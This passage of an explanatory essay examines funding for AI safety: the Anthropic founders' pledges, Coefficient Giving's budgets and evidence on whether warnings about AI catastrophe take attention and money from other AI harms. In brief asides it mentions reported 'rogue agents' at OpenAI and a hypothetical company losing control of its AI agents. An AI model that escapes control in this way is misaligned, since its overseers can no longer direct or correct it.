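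The founders have not publicly earmarked any of this money for AI safety. Anthropic's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients undecided. Dario Amodei described the pledge in January while discussing the concentration of wealth. The Bull Moose Project predicts that the founders' money will flood non-profits that oppose the Trump administration's policies. Some of it may, but KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report, cites the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that at least one co-founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

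According to Pixel Envy, the group shares an address and financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees. Pixel Envy also describes the group as on OpenAI's side in a contest with Anthropic over who gets to write AI policy. These ties are a good reason to check the group's figures, but the figures would have the same problems without them.

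### What Coefficient Giving spends on AI

Coefficient's headline totals cover all the causes it supports. Alexander Berger, who runs the organisation, says in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50% from the year before. He adds that over $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The couple therefore still provided roughly four-fifths of the total.

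Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. About half of that is a single allocation to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The other $1 billion has to cover AI, animal welfare and everything else, so Coefficient's AI spending for the year should be less than $1 billion.

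The older figures for AI alone are much smaller. Longterm Wiki lists about $46 million in AI safety spending by the organisation in 2023 and, citing the organisation's progress report, roughly $50 million committed to technical AI safety research in 2024. Redwood's $36 million grant, made in November 2025, equals nearly three-quarters of that 2024 commitment. Redwood may spend the grant over several years, but a funder that can make a single award this large has probably expanded its AI programme a good deal since 2024.

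Estimates of Coefficient's lifetime giving vary too. Smith puts it at $7 billion, KSL at more than $8 billion since 2014, and the Bull Moose Project at $3.9 billion. The Bull Moose figure looks too low for Coefficient's total giving and too high for its giving on AI alone.

Some AI safety organisations depend heavily on philanthropy. Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt that Open Philanthropy had supplied over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funds. When Smith asked whether organisations like Redwood would exist without philanthropy, Berger answered that this infrastructure "clearly would not exist". A critic could quote this answer to show how much of the field depends on a few donors' opinions.

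### Other money for AI

Large foundations also have money for AI problems other than extinction, including some that AI ethics researchers study. In October 2025 Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on democracy, education, work, culture and personal security. That averages $100 million a year, twice what Open Philanthropy committed to technical safety research in 2024. This doesn't show that ethics researchers now have more funding than safety researchers, because the coalition's subjects are wider than AI ethics and safety funding has probably grown since 2024.

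Some AI companies and executives also fund work on such problems. Canelakes reports that Anthropic has committed $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labour market, and another $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers in non-profits to help them use AI. Observer reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, contributed $14 million to a $60 million study of unconditional cash payments. The study followed 3,000 people on lower incomes in Texas and Illinois for three years. Neither company is an obvious source of money for independent research into discrimination or surveillance, which many ethics researchers do.

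Governments fund AI safety too. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. A draft US bill would give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works on testing advanced models. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* doubted that Congress would pass it. Berger told Smith that government institutes have struggled to keep staff, which he gives as a reason for philanthropists to fund the work first.

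| Money | Amount | Period | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt's first total | $0.5 billion | 2014 to 2023 | EA funders' grants on existential risk from AI, without AI ethics | Grants |
| Bull Moose Project, spending | $5.9 billion | Up to spring 2026 | A donor network's giving to many causes | Reported as spent |
| Bull Moose Project, pledges | $37.8 billion | No fixed dates | Apparently the Anthropic founders' pledges, for any cause | Promised, revocable |
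| Open Philanthropy, AI safety | About $46 million | 2023 | AI safety | Spent, by second-hand reports |
| Open Philanthropy, technical research | About $50 million | 2024 | Technical AI safety only | Committed |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | 2025 | All causes | Directed to recipients |
| Coefficient Giving | About $2 billion | 2026 | All causes, about half for global health | Expected |
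| Humanity AI | $500 million | Five years from 2025 | AI's effects on democracy, education, work, culture and security | Promised |
| British AI taskforce | £100 million | Announced in 2023 | Safety of advanced AI | Initial government funding |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $100 million a year | If the draft bill passes | Testing and standards | Proposed |
| Anthropic | Nearly $900 billion | Several years | Computing power and data centres | Commitments |

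The sums in the last row are much larger. Business Standard's *Anthropic makes a $1.8 trillion debut* reports that Anthropic alone has committed nearly $900 billion to computing infrastructure. Even if all of Weiss-Blatt's latest total had gone to AI safety, it would be about 0.3% of that amount.

Influence on policy doesn't grow in proportion to spending, so safety advocates would be wrong to take this ratio as proof that they can't be the powerful party in the dispute. A data centre costs billions because it is full of expensive chips, while a researcher who helps draft a bill costs little more than a salary.

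### The coming money from AI shares

Much of the philanthropy for AI safety so far has come from older technology fortunes, such as Moskovitz's from Facebook. Many of the next large donors will own shares in AI companies.

Berger based his projection of their giving on a May 2026 essay by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe. She estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees would have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% of it each year, charities would receive about $37 billion. Berger rounded this to "$40-ish billion" when he spoke to Smith, and compared it to four or five Gates Foundations. It would still be less than a tenth of American giving, which Canelakes puts at $617 billion for 2025.

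The projection depends heavily on its assumptions. Ransohoff says annual giving could approach $100 billion if the companies doubled in value and the donors paid out faster. The Next Web notes that a model this sensitive could also swing downwards, and that Berger was in effect restating it as the head of the organisation likely to benefit most.

The $40 billion covers all causes, and nobody knows how much would go to AI safety. Even a small share would transform the field. If donors gave it 1%, safety organisations would receive $400 million a year, eight times what Open Philanthropy committed to technical research in 2024. If donors gave 12%, the share of Open Philanthropy's past giving that went to AI safety according to Longterm Wiki, safety organisations would receive $4.8 billion a year, so a single year's funding would exceed Weiss-Blatt's latest total.

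Berger's figure was based on the assumption that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list on the stock market, and so far only Anthropic has. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after it raised $81.3 billion in the largest public offering on record. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, according to Business Standard. The OpenAI Foundation can start giving before then, and The Next Web reports that the foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026.

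Anthropic's listing gave a market value to several large charitable commitments besides the founders' pledges. The company has placed 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November, in a Public Benefit Fund, which it owns. Employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic matches them, in some cases three to one. TechCrunch estimated that the fund, the employees' shares and the matching shares were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. A few days later, on 23 November, the price had fallen to $87.64 before most of the holders could give anything away, and Canelakes recalculated the total at $144 billion.

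Most shareholders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the offering, and the founders may have to wait a year to sell some of their shares. Employees may put shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for passing the money on to working charities. The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable yet, and Sataua reports that it may pay particular groups of people directly instead of giving to non-profits.

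People who know philanthropy disagree about how quickly the rest will follow. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says in KSL's report that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks AI donors should feel more urgency. Adam Nash, whose company Daffy provides giving accounts to Anthropic's staff, says people in AI are already giving, but he has a business interest in their donations. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy warns that putting charitable money to use is hard in itself.

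### When critics depend on the industry's share price

The Next Web concludes that the organisations that examine frontier developers will increasingly depend on how highly investors value those developers. If AI shares fall, it argues, the budget for auditing AI will fall too, "at the same moment the case for auditing it strengthens".

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked roughly five knowledgeable people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One thought the chance was "not that low" and would have guessed higher than Claude's estimate of 10%. These are only guesses, but a charity with a 10% chance of losing most of its income should plan for that loss.

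The second half is less certain. A company short of money might cut its safety staff, which would make outside checks more useful. But a crash could also slow the development of more capable models and give everyone more time. One commenter whose remarks Chen collected suggests the loss might not matter much because "funding is worth much less in that world". That is too reassuring as a general rule, since a crash wouldn't shut down the models already in use.

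Chen suspects that two of the older donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, also have a lot of money invested in AI. Both were early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. That removes one reason to favour the company, but if the non-profit has kept the shares, the amount it can give still rises and falls with their value.

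Donors can end this dependence by selling their shares. Once an employee has sold $10 million of shares and given the cash to a safety organisation, a later crash in the share price doesn't reduce the donation. The risk is greatest while donors are waiting to sell, particularly if organisations hire staff in expectation of the money.

Shares also give funders a reason to avoid campaigns that would lower the share price, which differs from the incentive critics usually describe. If a hypothetical fund that pays for policy campaigns held $20 million in Anthropic shares, and one of its campaigns won a law that delayed the company's next model, a resulting 10% drop in the share price would lose the fund $2 million. Its managers would then have a financial reason to prefer milder campaigns, or laws that hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. A critic who says that safety groups profit from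 alarm would need to specify which kinds of alarm, because some would make the groups' donors poorer.

Some people have criticised Anthropic publicly despite the prospect of donations. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that Jacob Coxon joined a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing and called for a ban on self-improving AI systems. An open letter that week condemned the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good". These critics may never have expected a grant, though, so their protest is poor evidence of how organisations that do expect one will behave.

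Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, has argued that the field should diversify its funding and its approach before the new money comes in. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* quotes his prediction that "newly-minted lab millionaires" will soon want to use their wealth to change policy. Donors with no stake in AI would make safety organisations less dependent on the companies they examine, but they might be less help in a crash. A comment in Chen's collection reports that Anthropic employees seem to think an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy. If so, donors in other industries would also have less to give.

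## Do warnings about catastrophe take attention and money from other AI harms?

Funding for AI safety has grown, but that alone doesn't show that anyone else lost money. Critics who say others did lose money assume that one group's gain is another's loss. Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased software, made a version of this argument in October 2023, when she said that people who rank hypothetical existential harms above existing ones shift both resources and legislators' attention. A month later Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that speculative predictions should not crowd out nearer problems. Rules on advanced AI could have cost Meta money, so the argument can also serve people who want less regulation.

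### What the claim requires

The claim covers at least four resources, which are not equally limited: public concern, news space, legislators' time and research money. A newspaper has only one front page, and a committee has only so many hearing days. But a person can worry about two things at once, and a donor who becomes alarmed can give savings that no charity would otherwise have received.

People can easily misread a rise in AI safety's share of funding as a loss for work on other AI harms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that donors and governments spend $500 million a year on the risks and harms of AI, of which AI safety gets $100 million. Some years later they spend $900 million, and safety gets $200 million. A critic can truthfully say that safety's share has grown, from 20% to 22%, but funding for other work has also grown, from $400 million to $700 million. If the total had stayed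 at $500 million, the same gain for safety would have cut funding for other work to $300 million, as a literal reading of the fixed-pie claim predicts.

The rise to $700 million doesn't refute the critic either, because that figure should be compared with what the others would have received if safety had not grown. If they would have received $750 million, safety's growth cost them $50 million. Dividing that loss by safety's gain of $100 million gives a displacement rate of 50 cents per dollar.

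| Invented case | Others would have received | Others received | Displacement per extra dollar for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total is fixed | $400 million | $300 million | $1.00 |
| Safety takes some of their growth | $750 million | $700 million | $0.50 |
| Safety brings in only new money | $700 million | $700 million | None |
| Alarm about AI also helps the others | $650 million | $700 million | A gain of $0.50 |

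Nobody can observe what the second column describes. The last three cases would produce identical grant records, so a critic and a defender could both take them as support for their own views.

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 makes it especially hard to estimate how much attention and money other AI harms would have received without warnings about catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of existential risk caused the surge in AI investment. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about faster development. ChatGPT could also have raised interest in bias and copyright, and that rise could hide some loss of attention caused by the warnings.

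Even if most of the money spent on catastrophic risk would otherwise have gone to other research, that would not show that donors chose badly. Someone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of killing everybody within a few decades could accept a dollar-for-dollar loss to other research, while someone who thinks the chance is negligible will call the money wasted even if no other researcher would have received any of it.

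### Theories of limited attention

Sociologists studied competition between public problems long before the dispute over AI. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), Hilgartner and Bosk treated public attention as a scarce resource. Problems, and the people who promote them, compete for places in the media and other public arenas, each with a finite "carrying capacity". Drama helps a problem keep its place. Arenas also influence one another, so a problem that does well in one can spread to others.

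The blog post *Celebrity status* quotes a summary of the resulting hierarchy, in which a few problems become famous, a larger number hold some attention through the efforts of professionals and activists, and most stay on the margins. Extinction has an advantage because it is obviously more dramatic than a biased hiring program. But the model doesn't specify what counts as a single problem. If the public treats "AI" as one problem with many parts, a dramatic warning could help the whole subject into the top group, but if extinction and discrimination are separate problems, they compete for a place there.

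Public attention to a problem can also fade without competition from another issue. Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" in which the public becomes excited about a problem and then bored with it, whether or not conditions have changed. A fall in coverage of algorithmic bias would therefore be weak evidence that warnings about extinction had displaced it.

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, turned the idea of limited capacity into an equation. Let P be the share of the public that names an issue as the country's most important problem, and M the number of news stories about it. For each rival issue i, let Qᵢ be the share of the public that names it and Nᵢ the number of stories about it. Then:

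change in P = b × Σ(M × Qᵢ) − c × Σ(Nᵢ × P)

All the quantities on the right side of the equation come from the previous period, and b and c measure how strongly news changes opinion. The first term is the number of people the issue gains from its rivals through its own coverage, and the second is the number it loses through theirs. The theory is zero-sum because each issue can gain people only from another.

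Zhu tested the model on the US federal deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991. He combined opinion polls with counts of stories on the front page of the New York Times and on three television networks. War news drew people's concern away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and deficit news drew it away from the war around the government shutdown of October 1990. But coverage of either subject increased concern about the recession. Zhu attributed this to reporters often speculating about damage to the economy when they covered the deficit or the war.

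He counts four of the six relationships as competitive, though two of those four were not statistically significant. He also cites a study of news coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, which found that these subjects either had no effect on one another or reinforced one another. AI harms may be more like these related diseases than like a war and a budget deficit. A story about a company that lost control of its AI agents could easily lead readers to ask how the company handles their personal data.

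More recent work on a much longer period suggests that issues do compete for public attention. Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, analysed Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 and found the American public's agenda "essentially competitive". Issues involving material values were more likely to compete, while those involving post-material values were more likely to rise together. However, part of this competition comes from the poll question. Gallup asks people to name the most important problem facing the country, so a person who answers "AI" has usually left out another problem.

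### Public concern

Psychologists have a related hypothesis, the "finite pool of worry", that people who become more worried about one threat worry less about others. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tested it by tracking attention to and worry about COVID-19 and climate change in the United States, Italy and China during the pandemic. As people became more worried about the virus, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it.

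A British survey found much the same. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth, how serious they thought it was for themselves and their families, fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Concern stayed about the same even though, over roughly the same period, the share of British tweets with a known location that contained the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

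Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, also found fewer tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher. They interpret this as support for the finite pool of worry, but it fits a limit on attention just as well, because tweets are better evidence of what has people's attention than of how worried they are.

Other studies have had different results. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews research in which climate concern fell after the 2008 recession but, during the pandemic, fell only slightly in Norway and rose in several other European countries. In one experiment it describes, Europeans who read about COVID-19 or Russian military aggression supported climate policies less than people who read only about climate. Politicians may care more about support for a policy than about worry, so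 a cause could suffer if support falls even when worry does not.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested the idea on AI directly. Two had American participants and one was split between Americans and Britons, with 10,800 people in all. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat, another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

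Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some hypotheses will seem to be confirmed by chance, so the researchers also reported P values adjusted for this. By convention, an adjusted P value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

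| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
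| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. Only Study 2 produced a result that looks like distraction. Its participants rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. It did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them about every statement instead of one chosen at random. People rated immediate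 harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

This is good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make people care less about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about competition for attention and money. A rating scale has no fixed total, so a participant can give both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten. Studies 1 and 2 also asked people to rank risks, which forces a choice, but the article's test of distraction uses the ratings. Participants who read the existential headlines would otherwise have read nothing, whereas a newspaper story about extinction may replace a story about something else.

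The participants in Hoes's study did not have grants to award or laws to write. Hoes was suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that her results are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

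Behaviour outside the laboratory suggests something similar. Warnings about extinction received a surge of publicity in the spring of 2023. Afterwards, Google searches for "algorithmic bias" were about half a standard deviation higher than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the surge, and searches for "AI ethics" were a full standard deviation higher. Prominent critics of AI companies, such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers faster than before, perhaps partly by arguing against the warnings.

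A simple statistical model that also accounts for general interest in AI gives more mixed results. In that model, when searches about existential risk rise by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rise by about 0.3, while searches for "AI ethics" fall by about 0.1 and searches for "copyright" by about 0.3. Most of the other estimates are too close to zero to interpret. The model leaves out many things that could have affected these searches, and people search for copyright for reasons unrelated to AI.

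Some campaigners who warn of catastrophe now have a reason to talk about present harms too. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, say that campaigns about extinction have not led to lasting public action. They report that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners who act on this finding will publicise these harms more, but not necessarily the surveillance and discrimination that many AI ethics researchers study.

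### News space

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied to the *Nature* editorial by asking why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks. Hoes and Gilardi's participants apparently could care about both. But editors have to leave stories out. An American television newscast of the early 1990s had room for 12 to 15 stories, by Zhu's count, and the front page of the *New York Times* had room for about eight. Websites have far more room, but their readers don't have more time.

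Existential risks do not dominate news coverage of AI's harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that they made up 7.24% of the risk coverage in its international news sample. Cognitive risks made up 14.20%, and societal risks and risks to law and rights each received much more. Environmental risks made up only 1.86%, so a campaigner against the water and energy use of data centres could fairly complain that existential risks got almost four times as much coverage.

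These figures are shares of coverage, so they can't show whether one subject pushed out another. When one subject's share rises, the combined share of the others must fall, even if every subject gets more stories. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI risks one year, ten of them about extinction, and 200 the next year, 30 of them about extinction. The other risks fall from 90% of the coverage to 85%, but they go from 90 stories to 170. To find displacement, a researcher would need counts from the same outlets before and after a wave of warnings, and some estimate of what those outlets would have printed without the warnings.

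Averages can also hide differences between audiences. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared American outlets by their political leaning. Misinformation got a similar share of coverage in left-leaning (21.6%) and right-leaning (20.8%) outlets, but coverage of discrimination and of malicious use varied much more with an outlet's politics. Within one category of risk, right-leaning outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities that could cause mass harm or extinction. Someone whose usual outlets give discrimination little space may read mostly about catastrophe, even if the press as a whole covers both. Editors' politics could produce this pattern without any influence from safety organisations.

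Within a single news story, attention to one issue sometimes displaces attention to another. After the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, the government and the ferry's owner were both targets of blame, and when the media paid more attention to one, they paid less to the other. Something similar could happen after an AI accident if reporters ask only whether the system might one day escape human control, and not who approved its use.

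### Legislators' time

Politicians face many more problems than they have time for, and Zhu quotes the political scientist Robert Eyestone's observation that they often prefer to deal with one at a time. Warnings about catastrophe could therefore more plausibly draw attention away from other AI harms in a legislature than in a single voter's mind. Some legislators have worried about this. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The Lords did not rule out a catastrophe, but listed cyber attacks, terrorist content and disinformation among the near-term risks.

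The main American AI policy of 2023, President Biden's October executive order, shows little sign of distraction. It came after months of warnings about extinction, and it dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. Buolamwini, who was complaining about lost attention that month, called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and interference in elections. Introducing a bill takes little effort, so these bills show what interested legislators but not what they were willing to spend time passing.

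The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI, used to argue that warnings about catastrophe distract from other AI harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him saying that he was wrong, and that he had given up the argument more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi published. He distinguishes distraction in individual opinion from distraction among the coalitions that lobby for policy, and thinks neither has happened. He cites the Biden order as an early example of the ethics and safety coalitions benefiting from each other, although they were generally unwilling to work together. His change of mind carries some weight because he was conceding a point to people he often disagrees with.

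When Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, both coalitions lost provisions they had wanted, on discrimination and on the most powerful models. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that ethics concerns have hurt efforts to prevent catastrophe, the reverse of what critics describe, by making "safety" an unwelcome word to the Trump administration and many members of Congress. It says these people will discuss extinction once someone has explained the danger, but that it has become hard to get them to listen. The evidence for this is one advocate's impression of Washington, and the administration has since attacked effective altruism directly, which can't easily be blamed on ethics researchers.

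Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The organisers had written at the outset that they did not mean to play down bias or job losses, but thought existing national and international processes could handle them better. That is a reasonable way to plan a summit, since a local council can't do much about a runaway AI system, but it helps people with other concerns only if those processes have time and power of their own.

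Warnings about catastrophe can take attention from other AI harms even while public concern about every AI harm is rising. Suppose a parliamentary committee has ten hearing days a year for technology. If it spends five of them on loss of control instead of two, it has five left for everything else instead of eight, even if its members have become more worried about surveillance. The three days may come from a subject outside AI, such as rural broadband. The committee could ask for more days, but they would have to come from the rest of the parliamentary timetable.

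Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue more broadly, as summarised in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, that influential governance agendas can leave a "visibility gap" around documented social, political, economic and environmental harms. A harm in that gap might be left off the list of topics before anyone allocates hearing time. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* raises a similar concern about poorer countries. It cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's language models, and raises the question of whose livelihoods are at stake when wealthy countries decide which risk matters most.

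Legislators might also spend a lot of time on AI but ask the wrong questions. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* compares "safe AI" with campaigns for fairer policing and punishment, in which many reformers could challenge only how fairly officials treated each person, not the system itself. People who object to how AI companies gather data or use labour could similarly be left arguing only about technical testing. Counting hearings or bills can't test this prediction, because it concerns which demands activists will have to drop. A better test would be to look for campaigns that asked for limits on data collection and ended up with an audit requirement.

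Environmental policy has faced a similar choice for longer. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, while climate change gets much of the attention at international summits. Exposure to outdoor air pollution has fallen in rich countries over the past decade, even as climate change became a major political subject, but it has stayed roughly level and very high in poorer countries. Rich countries began cleaning up their air before most people had heard of global warming, so neither trend shows much about whether one concern displaced the other.

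### Research money

Foundations kept funding AI ethics organisations when warnings about extinction became popular. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. The MacArthur Foundation gave AI for the People $200,000 over two years in 2021 and $350,000 over two years in 2023.

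These are only a few successful applicants, and the list omits groups that were refused money. Foundations can also take many months to decide on a grant, so some of the 2023 decisions may reflect priorities set before the surge in warnings. Later commitments are better evidence. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, and two years later the Humanity AI coalition promised $500 million. These sums make a collapse in funding unlikely, although some of the money may be for subjects far from AI ethics, and nobody knows what the foundations would have given without the warnings about extinction.

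Researchers who study other AI harms are most at risk of losing funding when one institution pays for both kinds of work. For example, a public research agency might have £20 million for projects on the risks of AI. If, after a year of alarming headlines, its panel gives £12 million to research on loss of control instead of £5 million, funding for all other projects falls from £15 million to £8 million unless the agency obtains a larger budget.

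Safety work can also compete with other work for posts within an AI company's staff budget. A manager with 20 posts who assigns 15 to alignment has five left for privacy and discrimination. This competition may have affected the ethics researchers who lost standing in companies that now invest in safety, although a company could also have wanted fewer internal critics regardless of its safety spending. Company records of posts and applications would help distinguish these explanations, but companies rarely publish them.

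Research on catastrophic risks and research on other AI harms can compete for people even when total funding grows. A doctoral student who joins a safety fellowship can't spend the same years studying facial recognition. More funding can attract new students to both fields, but training them takes years. Until then, a well-funded field can hire experienced researchers away from a poorer one, even if neither field's budget has fallen.

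The fortunes that Anthropic's founders and employees have pledged to charity could bring more direct competition, because they have not yet chosen causes for most of that money. A safety organisation and an ethics organisation may soon ask the same employee for the same $10 million.

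## Does dependence on funders shape what safety researchers study and say?

A few philanthropic funders have had a large influence on who works on AI safety and which problems they study. It is much harder to establish whether their money has also made the findings more alarming. No published study seems to have compared AI safety findings by source of funding, the way medical researchers have compared drug trials.

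### Competition in any science

Scientists in every field need money and recognition. In the 1970s the sociologist Bruno Latour spent two years observing a biology laboratory in California, and in 1979 he and Steve Woolgar published *Laboratory Life*. They thought that credit was both a reward for good work and a way for scientists to fund their next piece of work. A grant pays for the staff and equipment that produce data, the data support an argument published in an article, and the article brings recognition that helps to win another grant. Hessels et al. call this the "credibility cycle".

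A safety researcher who publishes a warning and then applies for a grant is behaving much like a biologist who identifies a new hormone and then applies for one. This similarity weakens the simplest version of the claim that safety advocates are motivated by funding and influence. Wanting recognition is also compatible with honest work, since a scientist who publishes mistakes can lose credibility.

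But that safeguard works only if somebody notices the mistakes and has a reason to point them out. In most sciences, rival laboratories and anonymous reviewers catch some of them. Many AI safety researchers publish outside that system, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Some post their findings on LessWrong, a discussion forum. To join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, they must earn the trust of existing members, and a job in the field isn't enough. If the same group reads, judges and funds the work, a mistake they share could go uncorrected for a long time.

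Scientists also compete over what counts as part of their field. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for their efforts to define the field in ways that bring them authority and money. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed that science was useful when he compared it with religion and that it was theoretical when he compared it with engineering. Both descriptions were fair, and Tyndall used whichever one helped him against the rival he faced.

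What counts as AI safety is open to the same kind of dispute. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that counts any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as safety research. A study of biased hiring software would qualify. They find that this definition conflicts with how researchers and organisations in the field tend to talk about AI safety.

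How "AI safety" is defined matters once a funder sets money aside for it. After Britain announced its AI taskforce in 2023, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson published an editorial in *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?*. They complained that big companies were reportedly investing in safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. In their view, only a sociotechnical approach, which studies people and institutions along with the technology, could limit AI's dangers. This is also boundary-work, because Lazar is a philosopher and Nelson a sociologist, and their definition would make more room for people with their training, though they may still be right about what the field needs.

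Campaign groups also compete for donors. In 1977 the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald compared social movements to industries, in which organisations with similar aims compete for the same supporters, many of whom give money without expecting to benefit directly. They predicted that as a movement became more crowded, new organisations would adopt narrower goals and strategies, much as firms develop specialised products. They also thought organisers could define and even create the discontent on which a movement depends. Critics make a similar accusation against AI safety groups, but the theory covers movements in general, including those the critics support.

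### How money can change a field without anyone lying

Funders' small preferences in choosing people can add up, shifting opinion in a field without anyone changing their mind. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, half expect an AI catastrophe. Each year 20 newcomers join, chosen by funders who like people who share their concern, and 15 of the 20 expect a catastrophe. After five years, 125 of the 200 researchers expect one, so the share has risen from 50% to 62.5%.

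A researcher could look for this effect by asking the same people the same questions every year. If average concern in the field rises while each person's answers stay the same, newcomers must account for the rise. That alone wouldn't show that funders preferred worried people, since students in general might have become more worried as AI improved. Comparing rejected applicants with the people who got grants would help settle the question. If the rejected applicants were just as worried, funders were not selecting for worry.

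Selection can also result from convenience. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that he has to vet a stranger, while hiring someone he already knows is "just so much easier". An employer who hires this way may end up with like-minded colleagues without seeking them.

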